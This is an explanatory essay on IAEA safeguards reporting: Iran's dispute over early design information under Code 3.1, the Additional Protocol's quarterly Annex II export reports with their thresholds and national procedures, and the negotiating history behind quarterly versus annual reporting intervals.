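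A state first declares a planned reactor in its ten-year plans. Once the government decides to build it, the state provides design information and drops the reactor from the plans. When the state has chosen a supplier and can describe the site, it adds the site to the next annual update. The IAEA warns that the ten-year plan is not a substitute for early design information, and Ruritania's first update shows how a state might confuse the two. It still lists a new power station as a plan, although the state has chosen the site and the reactor type and intends to start construction by February 2005. The government has probably already decided to build the station, which would make preliminary design information due. If construction began on 1 February 2005, the first full questionnaire would be due by 5 August 2004.

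Early notice covers only facilities, meaning reactors, plants that process or enrich nuclear material, separate stores, and other places that customarily use more than a small amount of such material. A factory that makes centrifuges without handling any uranium is not a facility. The state must give notice of the enrichment plant that will use the centrifuges when it decides to build the plant, but it can declare the factory in the annual update.

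### The dispute with Iran

In 1992 the Board called on states to provide the information early, and asked them and the secretariat to adapt their subsidiary arrangements. This decision did not itself amend any state's agreement. A state becomes bound by accepting the new text, and Iran and the IAEA dispute whether a state can withdraw that acceptance.

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003. In 2007 it told the IAEA that it had suspended the code and returned to the old 180-day rule because its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither party can change the subsidiary arrangements alone and that the agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. Iran applied the code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped applying both the code and its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

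The IAEA's legal position seems stronger. If either party could return to the old timing whenever it liked, agreeing on a new timing would achieve little. In a resolution, the IAEA Board (2026) stressed that Iran's agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended" and that Iran has a legal obligation to apply the modified code. The EU has taken the same view in a statement to the Board. In a joint statement in September, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran was still not applying the code while it "continues developing new facilities" (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

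The most pressing case is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), or shown them the design plans, according to CNA's version of the story (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the bombing. In a report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*, the IAEA acknowledges that it does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material".

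Iran's explanation concerns security more than Code 3.1. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of military attack, but that it was committed to resuming its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed. The bombing makes it harder to tell how much of the delay comes from the dispute over Code 3.1. But even the old rule would not excuse the missing design plans if uranium is already in the plant or is due there within 180 days, and the IAEA cannot check either without access.

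## Reporting exports every quarter

A state must report exports of anything on the Annex II list in a separate report for each calendar quarter, due within 60 days of the quarter's end. For example, a factory that makes centrifuge rotor tubes appears only in the annual update, but any tubes the factory sells abroad go in the quarterly report. A state that exported nothing on the list still sends the report, marked "Nothing to declare".

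For each shipment, the national authority has to decide whether the item is on Annex II, confirm that it has left the country, and describe it in a standard form.

### Is the item on Annex II?

Annex II takes up 42 pages of the IAEA's model text and has seven sections: reactors, non-nuclear materials for reactors, reprocessing, fuel fabrication, enrichment, heavy-water production and uranium conversion. Most entries cover only equipment "especially designed or prepared" for the nuclear use. The phrase comes from the NPT, which forbids its parties to supply such equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. This wording keeps ordinary industrial goods off the list, as Mayhew (2022) explains in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*. For example, a metal vessel counts as a reactor pressure vessel only if its maker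 designed it to hold a reactor core.

| Field | Entry | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 1.2 Pressure vessels | Vessels that hold the core and withstand the pressure of the coolant, and major parts such as the top plate |
| Reactors | 1.4 Control rods | The rods, and their support structures even if supplied separately |
| Enrichment | 5.1.1(b) Rotor tubes | Cylinders 75–400 mm in diameter with walls up to 12 mm thick, made of listed high-strength materials |
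| Enrichment | 5.2.4 Frequency changers | Power supplies for centrifuge motors with an output of 600–2,000 Hz, frequency control better than 0.1%, distortion below 2% and efficiency above 80% |
| Reprocessing | 3.1 Chopping machines | Remotely operated machines that cut up used fuel |
| Reprocessing | 3.4 Holding vessels | Tanks that resist nitric acid, often very narrow so that the plutonium solution inside cannot start a chain reaction |

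An engineer can measure a frequency changer's specifications on a test bench, but the authority has to ask the manufacturer whether it was designed for centrifuges. Belgium wanted to limit the whole reporting duty to specially designed items. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States objected that this wording made the test subjective, since it depended on what the exporting country believed, and preferred technical parameters. Annex II uses both criteria, so an authority needs the item's specifications and the history of the order.

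Annex II leaves out "zero energy" reactors, meaning those designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. It still lists any reactor that its owner could reasonably modify to produce much more, and any reactor designed for sustained operation at significant power. Internal parts such as core support plates have no entry of their own because, according to the annex, they normally come with the reactor and are unlikely to be sold separately.

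### Materials that count only above a yearly quantity

Three entries have a minimum quantity.

| Item | Reportable above | Period | Counted separately for each recipient country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water and other deuterium compounds for reactors | 200 kg of deuterium atoms | Any 12 months | Yes |
| Nuclear-grade graphite for reactors | 30 tonnes | Any 12 months | Yes |
| Zirconium tubes for reactors | 500 kg | Any 12 months | The entry does not say |

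Heavy water and graphite slow neutrons, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and make plutonium without enrichment. Deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, makes up about a fifth of heavy water's weight, so the deuterium limit equals roughly one tonne of heavy water. The entry for zirconium tubes, which hold the fuel, lacks the words "for any one recipient country", so on a literal reading a state that sent 300 kilograms to each of two countries has passed the limit for tubes. A cautious authority would report both shipments.

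"Any 12 months" is a moving window. (The limits on uranium and thorium in the May trade report, by contrast, apply to the year.) Suppose a state sends graphite to one country for use in reactors:

| Shipment | Tonnes | Total over the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 June 2026 | 11 | 23 |
| 20 October 2026 | 9 | 32 |

The October shipment takes the total past 30 tonnes, so the graphite belongs in the report for the fourth quarter, due on 1 March 2027. Neither the model text nor the guidelines specify whether the state must also report the February and June shipments. It probably should, because the limit applies to the total, which includes all three shipments. Ruritania did the same with its uranium exports, listing each of three small shipments once they added up to more than ten tonnes. On this reading, the IAEA could wait 384 days to learn of the February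 shipment, far longer than for equipment with no minimum quantity.

Whether the next shipment is reportable also depends on its date. If the state sends another five tonnes on 1 February 2027, the 12-month total is 37 tonnes and the shipment is reportable. If it waits until 1 March, the February 2026 shipment no longer counts, the total is 25 tonnes, and there is nothing to report unless later shipments raise the total above 30 tonnes. A supplier that kept to 30 tonnes for each customer country in any 12-month period would never have to report graphite exports.

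The limits apply to exports from the country as a whole. If two companies each send 16 tonnes of graphite to the same country, the state has passed the 30-tonne limit even though neither company has. Only the authority can see this, and only if it collects figures on shipments below the limit. It must also judge whether the graphite is for reactor use, because Annex II leaves that decision to the exporter's government.

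### Has it left the country?

Domestic sales need not be reported, however sensitive the item, and neither do unused export licences. The protocol covers "each export", but its list of definitions does not include "export". An authority will normally rely on its own customs law, and it may need advice on awkward cases, such as a pump that goes abroad for repair and comes back. The model text has no exemption for temporary exports.

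The state gives the "date or, as appropriate, expected date" of export. The option of an expected date comes from drafts that asked states to report licence approvals, and it is seldom needed because the state writes the report after the quarter has ended. Under the guidelines, the state gives a single date, either the actual date or, failing that, the date on which the authority believes the item left. If one date is not enough, for example because a large order left in several consignments, the state explains this in the comments.

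### Filling in the entry

The IAEA's guidelines include a completed report for Ruritania's first, partial quarter, from 30 April to 30 June 2001. The second of its two entries reads as follows.

| Column | Ruritania's entry |
|---|---|
| Annex II paragraph | 2.2 |
| Identity | Nuclear-grade graphite made by United Carbon in Centerville, Ruritania; boron equivalent under 4 parts per million; density 1.63 g/cm³ |
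| Quantity | 34 tonnes |
| Location of intended use | Western Reactor Products, 401 East Columbia Street, Carbondale, Exportania |
| Export date | 1 June 2001 |

The identity column has enough detail to show why the item is on the list. Annex II covers graphite with a boron equivalent below 5 parts per million (boron absorbs neutrons, so it spoils graphite for reactors) and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. For equipment, the guidelines suggest giving the dimensions, capacity, materials and serial numbers. Ruritania's other entry covers three copper vapour lasers and gives their serial numbers, which would help the importing state if the IAEA asked it to confirm the delivery. A single entry can cover several items of the same type if they go to the same destination.

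The quantity is the number of items or, for materials, the weight. For some centrifuge parts, it is the most informative figure in the entry. Annex II notes that the stationary parts of a centrifuge are neither difficult to make nor made of unusual materials. But a plant needs so many of them that the number can indicate their intended use.

For the location, the state gives the name and address of the organisation that will use the item, which may not be where the item ends up. Western Reactor Products, for example, could well be a manufacturer, in which case the graphite would go into a reactor that the entry does not identify.

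Ruritania dated its report 11 August, 18 days before the deadline and 71 days after the graphite left. It had nothing to declare for the third quarter. For the fourth, it reported another 21 tonnes of graphite for the same company. That shipment was below the limit on its own, but it brought the 12-month total to 55 tonnes.

### How long the IAEA can wait

For equipment with no minimum quantity, the reporting lag depends on when in the quarter the item leaves. Reports on exports from January to March are due by 30 May, so the lag is 60 days for an item that left on 31 March and 149 days for one that left on 1 January. The lags for the other quarters are almost the same.

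| Exports in | Report due | Lag for the first day of the quarter | Lag for the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 30 May | 149 days | 60 days |
| April–June | 29 August | 150 days | 60 days |
| July–September | 29 November | 151 days | 60 days |
| October–December | 1 March | 151 days | 60 days |

These figures are for an ordinary year. In a leap year, the lag for an export on 1 January is 150 days, and the previous year's fourth-quarter report is due on 29 February. Under the guidelines, the count ends on the day the state sends the report, so a paper report could arrive even later.

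If exports are spread evenly over the year, the average lag is about 105 days, a third of the 317 days for the annual update. The quarter ends about 45 days after an export on average, and the state then has 60 days to report it. For the annual update, the year ends about 182 days after a change on average, and the state then has another 135 days. The shorter period accounts for 137 of the 212 days' difference, and the shorter deadline accounts for the other 75. If states had only 60 days to submit the annual update, its average lag would still be about 242 days.

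The IAEA may learn of a new factory from an export report almost a year before the state has to declare the factory itself, because the guidelines suggest naming the manufacturer. If a factory made its first rotor tubes on 1 January 2025 and exported some of them the next day, the state had to report the export by 30 May 2025 but did not have to declare the factory until 15 May 2026.

### Getting the figures from exporters

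The state has 60 days after the end of each quarter to report exports, so its exporters must report sooner. In the United States, they have 15 days. The *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011), which covers forms issued jointly by the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires a company that exported a listed item to file Form AP-M by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. The company sends the form to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with its contact details and a signed statement that the information is true and complete. For exports from January to March, the government then has 45 days, from 15 April to 30 May, to check the returns and compile the national report. A company that discovers a mistake has 30 days to correct it.

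This handbook is for sites that the IAEA has selected for inspection, and other licence holders use a parallel set of forms. The paperwork seems light. The government expected about 129 companies and other bodies to report under the protocol, and estimated that all the forms together would take them 844 hours and cost $43,205 a year, or about six and a half hours and $335 each.

Only companies with something to report have to file the quarterly form, so a missing form may mean that a company exported nothing or that it forgot to file. The government still has to decide whether "Nothing to declare" is true. It can compare the returns with export licences and customs records, which is one reason a state needs a working export-control system before it can report reliably. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes a 1997 speech in which Hans Blix,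 then head of the IAEA, made a similar point. He said the protocol would oblige states to have some form of export control, if only to know what was entering and leaving.

Exporters also have to know what is on the list. The US handbook reprints it in a supplement. British legislation reproduces extracts, including entries on reprocessing and enrichment equipment, under the heading *Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol*. A British company can therefore check its products against a domestic legal text.

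Licensing offices usually know more than the quarterly report requires. Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues (2014) suggest in *States’ reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* that other licensing information would help the IAEA, if states chose to provide it.

### Exports from the nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states include major suppliers of nuclear equipment, so their reports matter to the whole system, but their duties to report exports differ.

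The United States follows the model text and reports exports of Annex II items to any country, subject to its national security exception.

Britain reports an export only if it goes to a state without nuclear weapons. This limit is in Article 2.a.(viii) of its present protocol, signed in 2018, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018). The contents of each entry and the 60-day deadline are the same as in the model text. Britain must also confirm an import when the IAEA asks, but only if a state without nuclear weapons reported the export.

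China and Russia accepted narrower measures, so their export reports presumably have the same limit as Britain's. France's protocol probably works the same way.

The United States must therefore report control rods it sends to Britain, though Britain need not report sending the same rods to the United States. This does little harm, because the reports are meant to help the IAEA find undeclared work in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. If an item goes from Britain to China and then on to a third country, the second shipment is a Chinese export, and the IAEA relies on China to report it. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons, but the NPT does not recognise them as nuclear-weapon states, so Britain presumably has to report its exports to them.

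### Where the list came from

Annex II is a copy of the "trigger list" kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agree on common export controls. Exporting an item on the list triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board adopted the list for a voluntary reporting scheme, a forerunner of the quarterly reports.

The secretariat had wanted to use the suppliers' group's trigger list "as amended from time to time", so that the IAEA's list would change with it. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, developing countries, which did not belong to the group, wanted it made clear that using its list did not mean approving of the group or its work. They also wanted any later change to the IAEA's list to need the Board's approval, and the Board agreed.

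At first the Board did act, adopting the suppliers' April 1994 changes in December of that year and a new graphite specification from their October 1995 revision in March 1996. Both times, it approved the secretariat's proposal within about two months. The resulting list became Annex II in 1997. Goodman and Stern date its contents to April 1994, while Rosenthal and colleagues refer to the later revision. The difference matters little now that the list is about three decades old.

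Committee 24 spent hardly any time on the list. Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official, told the committee that he could not imagine a list that more experts had discussed in greater detail. The German representative doubted that the Board would want anyone to spend years going over it again.

### How the Board can change it

The negotiators expected technology to advance, but they disagreed about who should approve changes to the lists. The secretariat's first draft left the decision to the Board alone. Spain and Mexico objected that they did not always have a seat on the Board, and that their parliaments might resent being bound by a body in which they had no say. They wanted the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, to confirm each change. Egypt and Syria wanted each state's consent to be required. The secretariat replied that technical agreements increasingly allowed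 amendments without every party's consent. Germany feared that individual consent would be cumbersome and leave states with different lists.

Belgium's compromise became Article 16.b, which works as follows:

1. Someone proposes an amendment to Annex I or Annex II.
2. The Board sets up a working group of experts, which any IAEA member state may join.
3. The group makes recommendations, normally by consensus. They have no legal force of their own.
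4. The Board decides whether to adopt them.
5. The change takes effect four months later.

Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, pointed out at a 2022 discussion that an amendment would apply to every additional protocol in force (VCDNP, *Virtual Report Rollout*, 2022). That makes the procedure powerful, but it may also make governments reluctant to start it, since a state could acquire new reporting duties without ratifying anything.

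By 2023 nobody had used the procedure. Goodman and Stern report that no state or official had even made a formal proposal, and there seems to have been no amendment since. The closest attempt came in another Board committee, Committee 25, which met six times between 2005 and 2007 to consider ways of strengthening safeguards. One proposal was to consider updating the annexes, but Mayhew reports that the committee could not agree on any recommendation.

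### What the list lacks

The suppliers have kept revising their own list. By 2019 their guidelines had reached the fourteenth revision, with many new items and changes to old ones that Annex II does not reflect. In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2023), Mayhew reviewed 38 technologies outside the two annexes and picked 12 as case studies, nine of them for Annex II.

| Field | What Annex II lacks or leaves unclear |
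|---|---|
| Reactors | Coolant circulators; reactors below the "zero energy" limit; an up-to-date standard for coolant pumps |
| Reprocessing | Electrorefiners, which separate used fuel with an electric current; neutron measurement systems for controlling the process |
| Fuel fabrication | Any specific equipment, although the section covers fuel plants |
| Enrichment | Shut-off and control valves for centrifuge plants |
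| Heavy water | Complete systems for upgrading heavy water; ammonia synthesis converters |
| Uranium conversion | Systems that make uranium tetrachloride, the feed for electromagnetic enrichment |

Several of these, including the centrifuge valves and the neutron measurement systems, now have their own entries in the suppliers' trigger list. Annex II, the older list, has an entry for special valves in gaseous diffusion plants, which use an older enrichment method, but none for the equivalent valves in centrifuge plants. Its section on reprocessing was written around Purex, the standard chemical process, but electrorefining is becoming more important as countries develop alternatives.

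An old list can also confuse exporters. Annex II defines coolant pumps partly by an American engineering standard that has since been revised, so an exporter could omit pumps that belong in the report or include pumps that do not. Companies that classify their products by today's trigger list for licensing have a similar problem, because the quarterly report requires a paragraph number from a 1990s list, and an item that needs a licence may have no number on that list.

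Despite the gaps in the list, a state can voluntarily tell the IAEA about newer equipment. A revision could also remove items from the list. Mayhew notes that nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and that experts might conclude that reporting it no longer helps.

Agreeing on the technical changes is probably the easier part. Goodman and Stern observe that the simplified procedure now seems a significant hurdle because it has gone unused for so long. Mayhew warns that a review would fail if it became political from the start, as Committee 25 did, or if governments mistook Annex II for a list of items they had to control. Both papers recommend that the secretariat help with the preparations. Goodman and Stern suggest that it explain the benefits it expects from a new list and that national experts assess which exports the old list misses.

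They also propose updating the list for the voluntary scheme first, which needs only the Board's approval and no working group. This would be quicker, but it would yield little information by itself. In 2022, 35 states and the EU had committed to the scheme, but few states were still sending reports. The update would be useful mainly because governments could try out a newer list before deciding whether to make it binding.

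## Why exports are reported quarterly and sites annually

The IAEA's secretariat first proposed quarterly reports on nuclear equipment in May 1992, but its draft protocol of May 1996 called for states to report exports once a year, on the same date as their sites. Export reports became quarterly only while Committee 24 was working on the text.

Most of what follows comes from the history by Rosenthal and colleagues, which draws on the records of the Board and the committee. Arms Control Law's blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) praises it for covering the statements of many governments rather than one party's view. The history's chapter on exports covers what states report. A separate article-by-article volume covers the due dates and should include any reason a delegate gave for "quarterly" or "15 May". The drafts and the other debates support some explanations for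 the two intervals better than others.

### The secretariat's proposals of 1992

In January 1992 the secretariat proposed to the Board that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements report their exports, imports, production and holdings of the equipment and non-nuclear material on a list that the IAEA would draw up. They would report production and holdings by location. Other states would report their trade with these states.

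The IAEA would check that exporters' and importers' reports matched, and that each state's imports made sense for its declared nuclear programme. Inspectors would verify that the items had arrived at the declared facilities and that the facilities kept using them as declared. The reports on production and holdings were meant instead to give more assurance that a state had no undeclared plants.

The verification plan did not last long. After an informal presentation to Board members on 5 February, Hans Blix asked the Board to put off any decision on verification until it had decided on reporting. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Russia, the United States and China doubted that verification would do much more than add expense. France was willing to have inspectors look at equipment during routine inspections, though not exhaustively or systematically.

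Reports on production and holdings had little support either. The United States opposed both, and Canada opposed reports on production. Japan rejected the whole plan for equipment because it went beyond the 1971 model agreement and would require significant changes to national law. India said it would be difficult to get information from manufacturers. Nigeria, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, resisted anything that might conflict with national laws. In reply, Blix asked what governments would accept in exchange for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

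In its next paper, in May 1992, the secretariat kept only exports and imports but asked every state to report them. The IAEA would investigate if the exporter's and importer's reports conflicted, but inspectors would visit only states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The paper also set the quarterly deadline, requiring each report to reach the IAEA within 60 days of the quarter's end, or earlier if a safeguards agreement required it. Today's rule is slightly looser because the state only has to send the report by then.

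### The voluntary scheme of 1993

Developed countries generally supported the May paper, while the Group of 77 wanted more time to study it. The Board asked for a revision and agreed that, in the meantime, willing states would provide the information "as they deemed appropriate".

The January 1993 revision was narrower still. For equipment, it recommended reports on exports alone, because only these had enough support among governments. Most of the major supplier states had already told the secretariat that they would provide significant parts of the information.

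The Board approved the scheme in February 1993, after making clear that reporting was voluntary and that the scheme did not provide for verification. Sweden had wanted a one-year trial and Egypt a two-year one. China, Mexico and Algeria objected to calling a voluntary arrangement a "universal reporting system". The secretariat answered that universality was the eventual goal, and the Board settled on the word "scheme".

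Rosenthal and colleagues describe in detail what states agreed to report under the scheme, but their account of it does not mention an interval.

### Licences or actual exports

In October 1996 the secretariat told Committee 24 that it wanted to make this voluntary reporting a legal obligation, while allowing for the difficulties some states seemed to have with it. The committee had to decide what event a state should report.

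Under the secretariat's draft, a state would report every export licence it approved for a listed item, but actual exports and imports only "where available". A licensing office has the licence information on file before the goods leave, but a company with a licence may never ship anything. China, supported by Iran, made this point in October and argued that information on actual exports and imports was more important. Spain preferred to report licences alone.

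The chairman's next draft reversed the order. States would report actual exports, with licence approvals as a possible substitute if they had no export data. In January 1997 Britain, Nigeria, the United States, Canada and New Zealand asked for both exports and lic
ence approvals. The secretariat wanted even more information, including on licences that governments had refused, but said actual exports were more useful to it than licences.

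The chairman then dropped licences altogether, and the committee accepted the change. This made the report simpler and more reliable but less informative. None of the drafts covered refused licences, from which the IAEA could have learned what a country had tried and failed to buy.

### How import reports became confirmations

Import reports would have given the IAEA a second account of every transfer, but many governments had no records to report from. When the Board discussed the May 1992 paper, the European Community pointed out that many countries did not license imports of equipment. It suggested that exporting states send their licence information to both the IAEA and the importing state. The IAEA could then ask the importing state to confirm that the goods had arrived. Australia supported the idea.

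The committee again debated whether states should report imports. After its first session in July 1996, Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain proposed dropping import reports, and Canada and Korea agreed in October. Nine states objected, including the United States, Britain, Nigeria and the Philippines. Austria wanted importers to report more than the draft required, including how and where they would use each item, because the IAEA would need to know what happened to it after arrival. The United States suggested a compromise in which states would provide information on actual exports and imports when the IAEA asked.

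By January 1997 most of the states that spoke on the question wanted importers to do less. Germany, the United States, Canada, Brazil, France and four others proposed that an importing state should only have to confirm, on request, what an exporter had already reported. The previous October, three of the nine (the United States, Denmark and Greece) had opposed dropping import reports. Austria, Australia and the Czech Republic still wanted importers to report without waiting for a request, but the chairman adopted the narrower duty.

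The result is close to the European suggestion of 1992, except that the exporting state does not have to tell the importing state about the shipment. Rosenthal and colleagues note that such notice would make confirmation easier. Without it, an importing government may first hear of a delivery when the IAEA asks about it.

The narrower duty also removed a check on exporters. If an exporting state leaves a shipment out of its report, no import report will reveal the omission, and the IAEA cannot ask the importer to confirm a shipment that the exporter never reported.

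### From one deadline to two

The due dates changed while the committee was debating what states should report. The table compares the secretariat's draft, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, with the final text.

| Information | Draft of May 1996 | Protocol of May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | Within 180 days of entry into force | Same |
| Annual update | 31 March | 15 May |
| Trade in impure uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes | 31 March | 15 May |
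| Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | 31 March, for the previous year | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Further processing of waste | 180 days in advance | Same |
| Changes in the location of waste | 180 days in advance | 15 May, for the previous year |

The protocol set a tighter deadline than the draft only for exports of equipment. Under the draft, the IAEA could have waited 454 days to learn of an export on 1 January, compared with about five months now. Every other deadline in the table stayed the same or became looser. The biggest concession was on the location of waste. The draft would have given the IAEA six months' warning of a move, while the protocol lets a state report it up to 16 months afterwards.

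The change to quarterly reports was probably deliberate. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the speed of the negotiation to the secretariat's draft, which was already fairly complete. Since the committee was mostly refining that draft, it is unlikely to have given exports their own paragraph and deadline by accident.

Moving the annual deadline from 31 March to 15 May gave national authorities 45 more days. An authority that collects its companies' returns by 31 January has three and a half months to check them instead of two. That is a plausible reason for a later date, though it does not explain the choice of 15 May. The match with the date the Board approved the model protocol, 15 May 1997, seems to be a coincidence, since the committee had finished its work in April.

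### Explanations for the quarterly export report

The simplest explanation is that the protocol inherited the interval from the voluntary scheme. The secretariat said that it was converting the scheme into an obligation, and the protocol's deadline has the same two elements as the 1992 paper, a calendar quarter and 60 days. It is still an inference that the interval came through the scheme, and the 1996 draft counts against direct inheritance. If the scheme was quarterly, the secretariat relaxed the interval in the draft and the committee restored it. If the scheme was not quarterly, someone must have gone back to the 1992 paper or arrived at the same formula independently. Even if the protocol did inherit the interval, that would not explain why the secretariat chose a quarter in 1992.

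A second possibility is that governments could report exports often because their licensing offices already had the data. In the documents, the European Community gives this as a reason for relying on exporters rather than importers. That it also explains the quarterly interval is only an inference, and a weak one, because the 1996 draft relied on licence data even more heavily than the final protocol does and still asked for only one report a year.

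A better reason is that the IAEA needs to trace shipments promptly, but this too is inferred. The exporter gives an address for the intended use, but the importer can move the item the day after it arrives. Because the Board had dropped routine verification and the committee had dropped import reports, this address may be the only information the IAEA has about where the item is, and it will be more useful after three months than after fifteen. The secretariat's work programme of November 1993 provides some indirect support. One of its tasks was to analyse exports along with other information to identify "at an early stage" any inconsistency with a state's declarations.

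Two facts limit this explanation. The secretariat, which would use the reports, had itself proposed a yearly interval in 1996, so either it did not consider speed essential or it expected governments to refuse anything faster. And shipments of impure uranium for non-nuclear purposes can go astray as easily as equipment, yet states still report them once a year. The draft had covered both kinds of trade in the same paragraph, with the same deadline. Equipment must therefore have moved to quarterly reporting because of something about the equipment itself, such as its direct use in enrichment or reprocessing, and not merely because it crossed a border.

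The switch from reporting licences to reporting actual exports may also have played a part, though this too is an inference. If a government approves a licence on 1 December 2025 and the goods leave on 1 June 2026, the draft would have required the state to report the licence by 31 March 2026, two months before the shipment. The protocol requires it to report the export by 29 August 2026, almost three months after the shipment. Losing this early warning gave the committee some reason to ask for more frequent reports. However, the draft would not always have produced the earlier report. If the government had approved the licence in January 2025 and the goods had left in February, the draft would have allowed the state to wait until 31 March 2026, whereas the protocol requires a report by 30 May 2025.

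### Explanations for the annual update

In an outline attached to the 1996 draft, the secretariat called for annual updates because almost all of the information was "subject to change". This is almost the opposite of the seemingly obvious explanation for yearly site reports, which is that buildings and research programmes change slowly. The secretariat's reasoning supports updating the declaration rather than making it only once, but it does not show that a year is a better interval than a quarter.

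The slow-change explanation is therefore inferred, although the outline gives it some support. The outline allowed for more frequent updates of certain information about operations at nuclear facilities, such as movements of casks and cranes, if the state agreed. The secretariat was evidently willing to match the interval to the activity. But the annual interval fits the other parts of the update only roughly. A workshop can start making centrifuge parts as quickly as a trader can ship them, yet the state reports the workshop's activity only in the annual update.

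There is better evidence that governments and the secretariat wanted to limit the burden. The outline describes the information it requests as a reasonable balance between the benefits and the "practicalities and costs of regularly providing and using more information". The burden of "using" it includes the IAEA's work in processing what it receives. Governments had also worried about costs since 1992. But the passage in the outline is mainly about how much information states should provide, so applying it to how often they report is an inference.

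The difference in workload is a convincing reason for reporting exports quarterly and sites annually. To update the whole declaration every quarter, an authority would have to check each time with every university, mine, factory and site that might have something to report. For the export report, it needs information only from companies that export a short list of specialised goods, and most countries have few or no such companies. Most states therefore have to do little more each quarter than submit a form marked "Nothing to declare".

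The most likely explanation combines the 1992 formula with this difference in workload. Quarterly reporting of equipment was already familiar, it gave the IAEA more recent information about the goods that had mattered in Iraq, and most governments could accept it because it required little work. These reasons are not technical grounds for choosing three months.

### Faster reports on nuclear material

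States report nuclear material itself much sooner. The rules are in the 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153.

| Event | When the state must report |
|---|---|
| A change in the stock, such as a receipt or shipment | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| A physical stocktaking | Within 30 days of the stocktaking |
| An export of more than one "effective kilogram" | Normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping |
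| An import of more than one effective kilogram | As far ahead as possible, and no later than the day the importing state takes responsibility for the material |
| A suspected loss above an agreed limit | Without delay |

The effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. One effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium, 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Smaller exports to the same state within three months count together, so an exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large order.

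The lag for a change in stock is between 30 and 60 days, shorter than the shortest lag for most exports of equipment. There is no lag for a large export of material, because the IAEA learns of the transfer early enough for inspectors to identify the material, measure it if necessary and seal the containers before they leave. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors no similar chance to look at a consignment of centrifuge parts.

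This speed has a technical basis. Comprehensive agreements aim at the "timely detection" of diversion, and the IAEA has traditionally judged timeliness by how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Its standard goals were to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Equipment is further from a weapon, since its owner still has to build a plant and run it. That justifies slower reports than for plutonium but does not determine a particular interval, and the time a state needs will depend greatly on whether it has received a few spare valves or a complete set of centrifuges.

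### The missing inventory of equipment

The accounts for nuclear material let the IAEA check flows against stocks. If a store begins the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. If the staff find only 547 at the stocktaking, the operator has to account for the other three.

The secretariat's first proposal of January 1992 would have allowed a rough version of this calculation for equipment. The table shows what happened to each part of the proposal.

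| Text | Exports | Imports | Production | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, by location | Yes, by location |
| May 1992 proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1993 voluntary scheme | Yes | No | No | No |
| May 1996 draft | Licences, and actual exports where available | Where available | Output and capacity for certain items | No |
| 1997 protocol | Actual exports | Confirmation on request | Scale of operations for Annex I activities | No |

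Production reporting returned in a weaker form. In February 1995 the secretariat asked for the names of domestic manufacturers of major nuclear items, and in its 1996 draft it asked for their annual output and capacity. The United States wanted figures good enough to reveal a gross disparity between output and capacity, which might indicate undeclared work. Germany thought orders of magnitude would be enough. Belgium accepted reports on capacity but expected companies to resist disclosing their output. Brazil wanted to remove both figures. The committee settled on "scale of operations" without discussing what the phrase meant.

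Holdings were never restored to the text, although one part of the 1996 draft might have revealed some of them. Under that part, states would have declared the maintenance of certain items as well as their manufacture and assembly. The secretariat argued that a country might use sensitive equipment without making any, but would certainly have to maintain it. Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain wanted to delete maintenance, and the final Annex I leaves it out. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the committee expected few, if any, cases in which a state did only maintenance and did it at a place it did not already have to declare.

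Suppose a country imports 3,000 centrifuge rotor tubes and makes another 2,000, then installs 4,000 in a declared enrichment plant. The exporting state reports the 3,000 within about five months, if it has a protocol in force. The importing country declares the approximate scale of its own manufacturing once a year. Inspectors can learn about the installed tubes from the plant's design information and from their visits. But the country does not have to list the remaining 1,000, which could be spares, scrap or parts of a secret plant. The IAEA can ask about them if it suspects they exist, but its figures may be too rough to show that anything is missing. Under the January 1992 proposal, the country would have had to report how many tubes it held and where they were.

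The quarterly and annual reports therefore do not measure the flow and stock of the same goods. Even when both cover the same item, such as rotor tubes, the annual figure is how many a factory makes or could make, not how many the country has.

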